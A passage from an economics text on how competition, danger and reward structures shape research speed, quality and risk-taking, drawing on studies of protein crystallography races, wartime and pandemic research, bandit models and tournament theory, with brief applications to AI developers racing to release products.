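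Hill and Stein begin by modeling a scientist who works on a project for *m* years before publishing a result of quality *Q*(*m*). If the project's potential importance is *P*, the expected reward is e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*], where *r* is the discount rate, *p* is the chance of finishing first, and *a* and *b* are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. Waiting improves *Q* but lowers *p*. Important projects attract more scientists, which raises the risk of finishing second, so the model implies that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

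Most scientists in the study's period determined a protein's structure by growing crystals of it, exposing them to X-rays and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposited their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein or group of similar proteins. They measured quality with an index of three scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data was, how well the model fitted data that the scientist had set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds had implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

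Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit of the structure, which leaves out growing the crystals, a step that can take longest. They counted two teams as competing if they worked on nearly identical proteins at the same time and the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. About 8 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such a race. They measured importance by predicting each structure's citations using only what was known about the protein beforehand. The predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in citations.

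Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with structures at the 10th. The more important structures were almost 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished them about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, quality still fell with importance, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

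Important proteins might also be harder to solve, but controlling for molecule size, which predicts quality well, reduced the effect by only about 10 percent. As a further test, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

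The structural genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but quality fell more in ordinary laboratories as importance rose. The structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. From these differences, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made ordinary laboratories finish important structures more than four months sooner, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower. Quality also fell somewhat with importance in the structural genomics groups, either because they too cared a little about publishing first or because important proteins are harder for reasons other than size.

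The structural genomics groups were also much faster overall, taking about 0.6 years from X-ray experiment to deposit, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories. This was mainly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. The desire for credit can therefore delay a result as well as hurry it, and a group that isn't trying to win may share its results sooner.

The most direct comparison only partly supports the theory. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not measurably worse. Hill and Stein attribute the lack of a measurable quality difference to noise, since scientists react to the threat of a rival and most threats never become a recorded race. They also compared human proteins with others, because human proteins attract more competition for their medical uses. Races were about 3 percentage points more common for human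 proteins, whose structures took about two months less and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins don't differ in quality for other reasons, which is hard to prove. The evidence for faster work is therefore somewhat more direct than the evidence for worse work.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein gives some evidence that competition makes scientists work faster and less carefully. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project, randomly varied its description, and received 309 complete answers. Scientists who read that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of checks, such as repeating key experiments. Hill and Stein then extended the survey to other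 fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, for a total of 8,237 answers. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the checks in nearly all of them, though the effect on time was much larger. The answers describe imaginary projects, and only roughly one in ten scientists replied.

Scientists seem to rush even though the penalty for losing a race is modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lose a race are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although they receive less attention than the winners. If that is enough to make people hurry, a larger penalty could have a stronger effect, provided that extra time improves the work.

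A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires more detail. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures fell short of a recommended resolution for drug design. Scientists later deposited better versions, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But they usually had to start again with new crystals, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost roughly $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 a structure.

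Repair was possible because researchers can replace a poor protein structure with a better one later. If a rushed AI system caused irreversible harm, the result could be far worse than having to do the work twice. But Hill and Stein measured quality by accuracy, so their study can't show how much safety an AI company would give up for a given gain in speed.

Hill and Stein do not recommend reducing competition in science, because competition may encourage effort and attract the best researchers. They describe an informal rule that once protected careful work. In the early days of structural biology, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually left it to solve the structure. A second team had little to add by then, because growing the crystals was the uncertain part of the work. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures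 became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

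## Does imminent danger speed up research?

People who expect a war or an epidemic may do research because they fear the harm it would do, even if nobody pays them extra and no rival could get there first. But it is hard to tell whether fear causes a burst of research during a crisis, because governments usually also spend more, buyers stop haggling over prices and officials waive rules, all of which encourage research too.

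### The cotton shortage

British industry faced a crisis in the 1860s, and the government did almost nothing about it. British mills bought 77 percent of their raw cotton from the United States in 1860 and 17 percent from India. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The mills' output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. India was the only large alternative supplier, but its cotton was dirty, with short fibres and small seeds that clung to them. American gins, the machines that separate fibre from seed, tended to cut up the fibres.

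In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) counted British patents for 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types dealt with seeds and dirt, the main obstacles to using Indian cotton. Their share of the patents was 4 to 6 percent before the war, rose above 15 percent during it, and fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Improvements to carding machines, which clean and straighten the fibres, came first because mills could fit them to machines they already had. New gins took two or three years. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that the waste from Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868.

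The shortage redirected inventors quickly, but it doesn't seem to have made them more productive in general. Patents did not rise for weaving machinery or in other fields. The inventors also didn't need fear to motivate them, since mill owners would pay for machines that worked with Indian cotton. Many people doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery, so demand for the new machines seemed likely to last after the war.

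Inventors worked on the cotton they could get, although the proverb might suggest that they would look for ways to use less of the scarce American cotton. In the model that Hanlon takes from Daron Acemoglu, the result depends on how readily buyers replace one kind of cotton with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the supply of Indian cotton relative to American grows by a factor of *k*, technology for Indian cotton eventually improves by a factor of *k*^(σ−1) relative to technology for American cotton, and the relative price of Indian cotton changes by a factor of *k*^(σ−2). If the relative supply doubles and σ is 1.5, the relative technology improves by 41 percent and the relative price falls by 29 percent. If σ is 3, the relative technology improves fourfold and the relative price doubles, although Indian cotton has become more plentiful. If σ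 is below 1, inventors favour the scarce cotton.

Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton. From late 1862, its relative price recovered and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which sold in amounts too small to interest inventors, remained relatively cheap while they were plentiful. This fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 2, though direct estimates are imprecise and range from 1.96 to more than 5.5. A shortage can therefore attract research when people have a usable substitute they are willing to buy.

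### The wartime research office

In June 1940, few Americans felt threatened by the war in Europe. But senior scientists led by Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, expected the country to be drawn in and thought its weapons were badly out of date. They persuaded President Roosevelt to create a research committee, which a year later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the OSRD worked.

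OSRD ran almost no laboratories of its own. It surveyed universities' staff and equipment, then hired whoever could start soonest and do the work well, with little regard for cost. For weapons research, specialists in one of its sections drew up a proposal with military officers, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. A project could pass review within a week. The researchers then started work under a letter of intent, often weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

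A typical OSRD contract ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. The researcher agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, and OSRD did not dictate the method. It also paid overheads, which was new. When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD paid for several competing ones.

Companies still bargained during the emergency. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They feared lending their best people at cost, only for the government to license the results to competitors. In most industrial contracts, OSRD then agreed to let the company patent its inventions, while the government received a free licence for military use.

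OSRD's annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later. In total it spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices, on about 2,500 contracts. This was 10 to 100 times what the whole federal government had been investing in research. The work produced nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. OSRD helped develop radar and a fuse that used radar to explode a shell near its target, and it supported mass production of penicillin.

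The effects outlasted the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares patenting by technology and county before and after the war. Before 1940, the places where OSRD would pay for the most research followed the same trend as the others. By 1970 they were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than places without OSRD money. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents were ten times their pre-war level by 1960. Much of the growth came from companies and inventors who had not taken part in the war effort, and it did not depend on continued government funding.

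This is strong evidence that a large, sudden research programme can change where a country innovates and in which fields. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fear, because every place in the comparison was in the same war. The places differed in the money they received and the researchers it brought together. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had worked on OSRD projects. At that stage, a small group of people who saw the danger early and had access to the president mattered more than public alarm.

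### Clinical trials in 2020

China published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 12 January 2020. Nobody had ever developed a vaccine in less than four years. By December, several countries had authorised two COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna.

To find out how unusual the response was, Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation*, first estimated how many new clinical trials to expect from the size of a disease's market. They measured the market for each of 75 groups of diseases by the number of deaths, giving more weight to deaths in rich countries. A disease with twice the market had only about 41 percent more trials. This may be because good ideas and researchers are scarce and managers are cautious about very large projects. Governments also press companies to keep prices low when a drug has many users.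 AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson both promised not to profit from their COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic.

COVID-19 had 4 to 26 times as many trials as this pattern would predict from its market size. An earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaule (2021), put the figure at 7 to 20. Even the lowest estimate is large, because trials grow so slowly with market size that the market would have to be 16 times as large to produce four times as many trials. At the peak, up to half of all new trials were about COVID-19. Medical research evidently had a lot of spare capacity, since the total number of trials rose by 38 percent in 2020 and trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent, as Agarwal and Gaule report in *what does covid 19 research and development response tell about innovation*.

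Some of the excess may have come from the disease being new. The first hundred trials for a disease probably teach doctors more than the next hundred, and nobody had run any for COVID-19. Agarwal and Gaule could not separate this from other causes, because their data contained no other new disease of that size. They also counted the trials but did not measure their quality.

Hospitals, universities and other public institutions ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, but they had also run about 60 percent of trials for all diseases in 2019, so their share alone doesn't prove that the public sector led the response. The public sector's role also depended on the kind of research. According to Medical Economics, public funders paid for 62 percent of treatment trials and the drug industry for 25 percent, while for vaccine trials the industry paid for 43 percent and public funders for 35 percent.

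A publicly funded British trial with no obvious commercial motive identified one of the most useful treatments for Covid-19. The trial began in March 2020 and recruited more than 11,500 patients. By June it had found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by up to a third.

The American government signed contracts at below-market prices through Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme. Unlike the donors in an advance market commitment, it paid for trials and factories up front, whether or not a vaccine succeeded. American and Chinese vaccines moved through development about two months faster than those from other countries. Agarwal and Gaule think early public support may explain the gap, but they did not test whether other differences between the countries could explain it.

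### What danger adds

In each of these cases, somebody wanted the result and could pay for the work, whether that was a mill owner, an army or a health ministry. British inventors adapted to Indian cotton without public money and without anyone suspending the rules, so neither can be essential. Emergency authorisation brought vaccines to patients sooner in 2020, but the vaccines had to be developed first. Guaranteed demand at a generous price wasn't necessary either, since the COVID-19 vaccines arrived without it.

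Researchers also built on earlier work. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, because an emergency leaves time only to apply existing knowledge. American radar depended on the cavity magnetron, a device British scientists brought over in the autumn of 1940 that generates very short radio waves. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, before the war. The first two COVID-19 vaccines used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, and researchers had spent decades learning how to use it. Thomson's *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation* finds that advances in firearms, shoemaking machinery and petroleum during the American Civil War also grew out of companies, networks and inventors that were active before the war.

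Fear may still have mattered by making people willing to do things they would normally refuse. British officials gave the Americans their most valuable radar secret, whereas structural biologists keep their work secret when they fear that a rival will publish first. Leading scientists dropped their own projects, and Congress paid for several approaches to the same problem even though most might fail. Conant later wrote that people "outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." But he had helped run the programme, and Gross and Sampat warn that its leaders had policies to promote when they wrote its history.

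### Dangers that attracted little research

People remember the crisis programmes that succeeded, so danger seems to speed up research more than it does. Scientists identified the Ebola virus in 1976, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccine until 43 years later, according to *Why is repositioning public health innovation towards a social paradigm necessary*. Coronaviruses caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, yet *Using the International Pandemic Instrument to Revitalize the Innovation Ecosystem* points out that there was still no vaccine or treatment for any coronavirus by 2020.

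According to *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, researchers registered 1,000 trials for COVID-19 in about three months. They had registered 509 for H1N1 influenza, 140 for Ebola and 21 for MERS. Declarations and warnings from the World Health Organization (WHO) seemed to have little effect on when trials began, and rising case numbers may have prompted the trials instead.

The lack of research may have been partly sensible, because Ebola and MERS infected relatively few people and health workers contained the outbreaks with isolation and other cheap measures. *The COVID‐19 pandemic and long‐term incentives for developing vaccines* argues that companies did so little because demand was low, not because patents failed. But a contained outbreak can still be a warning about the next one, and no company could earn much by preparing for it.

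Whether the victims can pay also matters. *A Window of Opportunity* quotes Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, on the three major infectious killers, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Only HIV has really good drugs, he said, because it has a market in the United States and Europe. A good new antibiotic would sell very little even in rich countries. Bacteria are becoming resistant to the existing drugs and doctors want new ones, but they would keep a new one in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it too. Research on anti-infective drugs was declining at the end of 2020, in the middle of a pandemic.

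A danger that is certain but slow, or that mostly threatens poor people, can attract less research than a much smaller danger that is already harming people in rich countries.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany might build one first. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for the early research on fission, and the army took over the research in 1943.

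Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos in early 1944. Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005) reproduces a passage from a 1985 article in which Rotblat explains how he had justified the work to himself. He believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one, by threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that they would drop it on anybody. He later thought this argument was foolish, partly because a threat would not have deterred Hitler.

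He began to doubt the purpose of the work that March. In another extract from the article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History publishes as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also thought the bomb would come too late to be used against Germany. In an interview in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

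Near the end of 1944, Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before. He resigned from the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists who stayed tested the first bomb that July.

This comes close to the thought experiment of removing one cause and keeping everything else the same, because the work continued after the fear that had started it was gone. Rotblat gives several reasons, based on conversations at the time and later. The one he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to know whether the theory was right and put off debating the bomb's use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped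 but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

Curiosity and careers are part of the prize, so on this account the prize could sustain research that fear had started. The war with Japan was an outside danger, but not the one that had justified the project. Groves's remark about the Soviets suggests that at least one leader already saw them as another opponent. Cost probably mattered too, because by late 1944 the government had built the huge plants that made the bomb's fuel, so finishing the bomb was much cheaper than starting it had been.

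Rotblat's explanations are one man's impressions, published 40 years later, of people he disapproved of. Security officers also forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so they couldn't weigh his argument or join him. The case shows that research can continue after the original danger is gone, though without fear of that danger the project might never have begun. For much of the project, the Allies were also racing against a rival, Germany, that had already dropped out. They hurried because they believed it was still competing, and they had no reliable way to find out that they were wrong.

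### Danger from outside and danger from the research

The danger in all these cases came mainly from outside the research, so each month of delay had a downside. If the research itself is dangerous, delay can prevent harm by giving people time to make the work safer. Whether danger is a reason to speed up or slow down therefore depends on where it comes from.

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of hurrying. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that a new technology would prevent. Researchers can finish the technology in 10 years, with a 1 percent chance that it causes an equally bad disaster itself, or hurry and finish in 5 years, with a 5 percent chance. The total chance of disaster is about 19 percent if they take their time and 14 percent if they hurry, so hurrying is safer. If the outside danger is only 0.5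 percent a year, the totals are about 6 percent and 7 percent, so taking their time is safer. The totals are equal when the outside danger is about 0.8 percent a year.

A rival's progress counts as an outside danger only if the rival is likely to succeed and to do harm with what it builds, and if finishing first would reduce that harm. Losing customers to the rival is not enough. In the example, suppose the 2 percent danger comes from a rival and would continue whether or not the researchers finished their own version. Hurrying would then prevent none of that danger and would still add 4 percentage points to the risk of an accident.

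Some arguments for hurrying AI research pass this test more easily than others. A government that expects a hostile state to attack it with AI may be able to defend itself with its own AI, which matters for the rivalry between the United States and China. But if the fear is that nobody could control a very capable AI system, whoever built it, then building one first helps only if the first builder is more careful and its success also makes others safer.

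One side's research can also be an outside danger to the other. Rotblat recalls that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who sometimes visited his room at Los Alamos, was already worried about a nuclear arms race between East and West. The Allies were building the bomb to meet a danger from Germany, but once they had it, the Soviet Union would have a reason to hurry too.

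## How does exploring the unknown differ from taking a gamble?

Exploration means trying an option whose payoff is unknown in order to learn whether to keep using it. Risk-taking means accepting a wider spread of outcomes, whether or not anybody learns from them. People who rush into new research accept unpredictable results, some because they want to learn and others because they prefer a long shot to a safe option. A laboratory that tries a new training method on a small AI model is exploring. A company that spends its last money on one unproven product is taking a risk, and if the product fails, the company will close before it can use what it learned.

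Exploration and risk-taking are easy to confuse because trying something unknown always involves some risk. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, lists risk-taking as part of exploration, along with search, experimentation, play and discovery. He contrasts exploration with exploitation, which means refining and using what already works. Distinguishing exploration from risk-taking matters for dangerous research because different incentives encourage each.

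### What one trial is worth

Economists often analyse exploration as a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, an old term for a slot machine. A player has several machines with uncertain payoffs and must choose in each round between the one that seems best and another that might be better.

Suppose a known option pays 1 a round, while an unknown option has a 0.25 probability of paying 3 in every round and otherwise pays 0 in every round. The unknown option's expected payoff is only 0.75 a round, so a player with one round left should avoid it. With ten rounds left, the player can try it once. If it pays 3, the player keeps it and earns 30 in total. If it pays 0, the player goes back to the known option and earns 9. The average is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9 = 14.25, compared with 10 for never trying the unknown option.

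The whole advantage of exploring comes from learning. If the unknown option were instead a lottery that paid 3 with probability 0.25 in each round, regardless of earlier results, one play would be just as risky but would not help predict later rounds. Playing once and then returning to the known option would give 0.75 + 9 = 9.75 on average, which is worse than the 10 from choosing the known option every time. In both cases the first play yields 0.25 less on average than the known option, but in the original problem it also provides information that raises the expected total by 4.5.

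Now suppose that a bad draw destroys everything, including the known option. The player still earns 30 one time in four but otherwise gets nothing, so the average falls to 7.5 and trying the unknown option is a mistake. The odds and the prize haven't changed, but the player can no longer go back. If only some bad draws destroy everything, trying the unknown option is worthwhile for the player as long as that share is no more than about 63 percent. If each of these draws also causes other people a loss of 100, the trial is worthwhile for everyone together only if the share is below about 5 percent. Between 5 and 63 percent, a player who ignores the loss to others, the hazard externality, will explore when it should not.

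A rival can make the unknown option attractive even when learning about it has no value. Suppose there is only one round, a rival is sure to score 2, and only the higher score wins. The known option scores 1 and always loses, while the unknown option has a lower average score but wins one time in four. A player who is behind will choose the unknown option, even though there is no later round in which to use the result.

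### Rewards that encourage exploration

March explains that organisations tend to drift away from exploration because its benefits are less certain than those of exploitation, come later, and often go to a different part of the organisation. People get quick, clear feedback on what they already do, so they become better at it and have less reason to try anything else. They can become so skilled at an inferior method that a superior one looks worse when they first try it.

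March illustrates the value of disagreement with a simulated organisation of 50 members and a set of official beliefs about 30 facts. The members adopt the official beliefs over time, while the organisation updates those beliefs by copying members who know more. The official beliefs ended up more accurate when members were slow to conform, because the organisation could learn only from people who disagreed with it. When members conformed quickly, moderate turnover helped. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they knew some things the organisation didn't.

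*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a two-period bandit problem to show that pay can also discourage exploration. Suppose a researcher's usual method succeeds half the time. A new method either succeeds 80 percent of the time or never works, with equal probability, so it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding on the first try. The researcher can try it, keep it after a success and return to the usual method after a failure. This gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes on average, compared with 1 from using the usual method twice.

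More generally, if the usual method succeeds with probability *p*, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance to *q*, exploring is worthwhile when the new method's initial chance is at least *p*/(1 + *q* − *p*). In the example, the researcher should accept a chance of success as low as about 38 percent in the first period, instead of 50 percent, in return for information.

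Whether the researcher actually explores depends on the terms of employment. The table shows average earnings when each rewarded success pays 1.

| Terms | Try the new method first | Use the usual method twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every success | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Pay for every success, with dismissal after a first-period failure | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Pay only for success in the second period | 0.62 | 0.50 |

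The threat of dismissal makes the usual method more attractive, while ignoring the first period's results gives the researcher a clear reason to explore. In Manso's full model, the employer also has to prevent shirking and can't see which method the researcher uses. The best contract for exploration then pays nothing for early success and rewards later success. A researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is likely enough to fail at first, the contract may reward early failure, because it is then a sign that the researcher tried the new method.

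The employer must commit to these terms in advance. Manso finds that a series of short-term contracts makes exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain. The threat of dismissal has mixed effects because it discourages both shirking and exploration.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. A letter from the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy in the business district and said that he had never tried another location. The school was the best location, but it required a very different recipe and a lower price, so participants who moved there without changing much else would earn less at first.

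One group received a fixed wage, and another received half the profits from all 20 periods. A third received half the profits from the last ten periods only, so early failures did not reduce their pay. By the end, about 80 percent of the third group were selling at the school, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those paid a share of profits from all 20 periods. People on a fixed wage were free to experiment but had less reason to do it carefully. Only 55 percent of them kept proper notes, compared with 82 percent of the third group.

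Two more groups also shared the profits from the last ten periods, but their game would end halfway if they earned too little in the first ten. In one group, only 45 percent of participants found the best location. In the other, whose members would receive a payment if their game ended early, 65 percent did. Following the old manager's advice earned enough to meet the threshold, so people could avoid an early end by playing safe. This is good evidence that the timing of rewards affects exploration, but the stakes were low, since participants sold imaginary lemonade and earned only about $24 each.

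### Scientists with time to fail

Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They approved the grant but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later called this a big gamble, because he would have lost his funding if he had not produced good results in time. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

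*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce its comparison of NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder. A typical NIH grant paid for a specific project for three to five years, and scientists who failed to deliver had trouble renewing it. HHMI funded people for five years at a time and let them change direction. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other money.

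HHMI did tolerate early failure. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted whether the appointment was renewed at the second review but not at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists before appointment. By their preferred estimates, HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent of papers by 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper. They took up newer topics and changed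 direction more. The difference in output did not appear until four or five years after appointment.

HHMI scientists had more hits and more flops, as one would expect if they explored more, whereas simply choosing better scientists should have produced fewer flops. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money than NIH scientists, and did not publish more papers per dollar. The study is fairly strong evidence that the HHMI package changes what scientists work on, but weaker evidence that the change comes from tolerance of failure rather than from money or freedom.

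A failed experiment in these laboratories usually used up time and money, and the scientist could then try something else. If one failure could do permanent harm, a funder that forgives it would be encouraging scientists to play the fatal version of the bandit problem. The funder could still forgive failures at a stage when they are harmless, such as a small test that shows that a method is unsafe. If a developer's staff expect to lose their jobs over such a result, the developer may never run the test.

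### Letting a rival go first

A company may also explore too little because it can learn from another company's trial. Suppose two companies face the original bandit problem, the unknown option is either good for both or bad for both, and each can see the other's results. If one company tries the option in the first round, it earns 14.25 on average. The other company can watch, earn 1 in that round, and then make the right choice for the remaining nine, for an average total of 14.5.

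If a company plans to try the option in the second round unless its rival tries it first, it does better to wait whenever it thinks the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of going first. If a bad draw also lowers the payoff of the company that makes the trial by an extra 2, waiting is better once that chance exceeds 22 percent. But if the extra harm would hit both companies regardless of which one made the trial, a company that waited would not escape it, so it would have no additional reason to wait. Letting others go first therefore slows research much more when the danger falls on the researcher alone than when it falls on everyone.

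If the option has only a 4 percent chance of being good, neither company tries it first, because the one that did would lose 0.16 on average over the ten rounds. But the company that watches would gain 0.72 from the trial, so the two together would gain 0.56.

Economists use the term strategic experimentation for situations in which companies can learn from one another's trials. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) found that the desire to free-ride on others' experiments reduces exploration. This is partly offset because a company may experiment more if good news would persuade others to experiment too, since it could then learn from them. In the model of Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005), the first success settles the question for everyone, so this encouragement disappears. Companies give up at the point where a lone company would, even though further trials would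 still be worthwhile for the group.

In both models, companies affect each other only through information, and a company that watches can adopt another company's discovery without losing customers to that company. These assumptions fit farmers watching a neighbour try a new seed better than they fit companies racing for one market. When the first company takes most of the market, a company that waits may lose more by coming second than it gains from what it learns by watching.

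### Gambling to come first

When only first place is rewarded, a company may prefer an option with a lower average score. Suppose each rival is equally likely to achieve any score from 0 to 100. The company can score 60 for certain or take a gamble that gives it 95 or 5 with equal probability. The gamble averages only 50, but the better choice depends on the number of rivals.

| Rivals | Chance of coming first with a certain 60 | Chance of coming first with the gamble |
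|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 5 | 8% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 30% |

A reliable 60 almost never beats ten rivals, because that takes an exceptional score. March finds a similar result when performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Only the average matters against one rival, but variability matters more as rivals are added, and the average becomes irrelevant as their number approaches infinity. Training, careful analysis and good coordination usually make performance better and more reliable, so they can reduce an organisation's chance of coming first even as they raise its average. Safety checks could have the same effect if they rule out the boldest designs.

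Hans Hvide (2002) studied tournaments in which workers choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. Rewarding only the best result led to too much risk and too little effort, because luck can replace effort when outcomes vary widely. Hvide suggested rewarding whoever comes closest to a set target, so that an extreme result no longer wins.

Luís Cabral (2003) studied races in which companies choose between safe and risky research, and found conditions under which the leader plays safe and the laggard gambles. The leader wins if nothing surprising happens, so the laggard's best hope is a surprise. In the patent-race models discussed earlier, laggards make less effort, but a company that has fallen behind can spend less and still choose riskier research.

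Limits on losses, such as the one bankruptcy imposes, also encourage gambling. Suppose a company worth $100 million has a project with an 80 percent chance of earning $60 million and a 20 percent chance of doing $500 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $52 million on average. If it can't lose more than it owns, it gains $28 million on average, and would gain the same amount if the potential harm were ten times as large.

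A payment that protects an employee from failure also limits losses, so it can encourage either exploration or recklessness. In Manso's contract, the employer bears the cost of early failure, and the employee receives most of the reward only if the work later succeeds. The company in the last example keeps its winnings immediately and leaves most of the harm to strangers.

### Whether danger makes organisations bold or rigid

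Psychologists and management researchers disagree about what people do when things go badly. Some argue that people take more risks. According to March, theories of limited rationality usually assume that people search for something new when the best option they know falls short of a target, and stop searching when it meets the target. Similarly, according to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people often gamble to avoid an otherwise certain loss.

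Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton (1981) argued that threats often make organisations rigid. People under threat consider less information, leaders centralise control, and everyone relies on familiar routines. This can work well if the threat resembles an old one that the routines were designed for, but it is dangerous when the threat is new.

James March and Zur Shapira proposed a way to reconcile the two accounts. Managers who are thinking about a missed target will take more risks to reach it, while those who are thinking about whether the organisation will survive may become much more cautious. Both reactions can be sensible in the tournament example. Against ten rivals, the gamble gives a company a 30 percent chance of coming first and a 30 percent chance of coming last. With the certain 60, it will almost never do either. The company should gamble if only first place is rewarded,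 but play safe if last place means closure.

The wartime research office described earlier does not fit the idea of rigidity well, since it paid for several competing methods during an emergency. But the emergency brought its researchers more money and freedom, whereas a failing company usually has less of both. An AI developer that has slipped to third place but has plenty of cash may therefore react differently from one that is about to run out. To predict which will take more risk, we would need to know what each company's managers fear most, and the theories don't cover that.

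### Releasing too early and waiting too long

The wish to be first and the wish to let others test first can exist in the same market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes both motives in a model of two companies deciding when to release an AI product.

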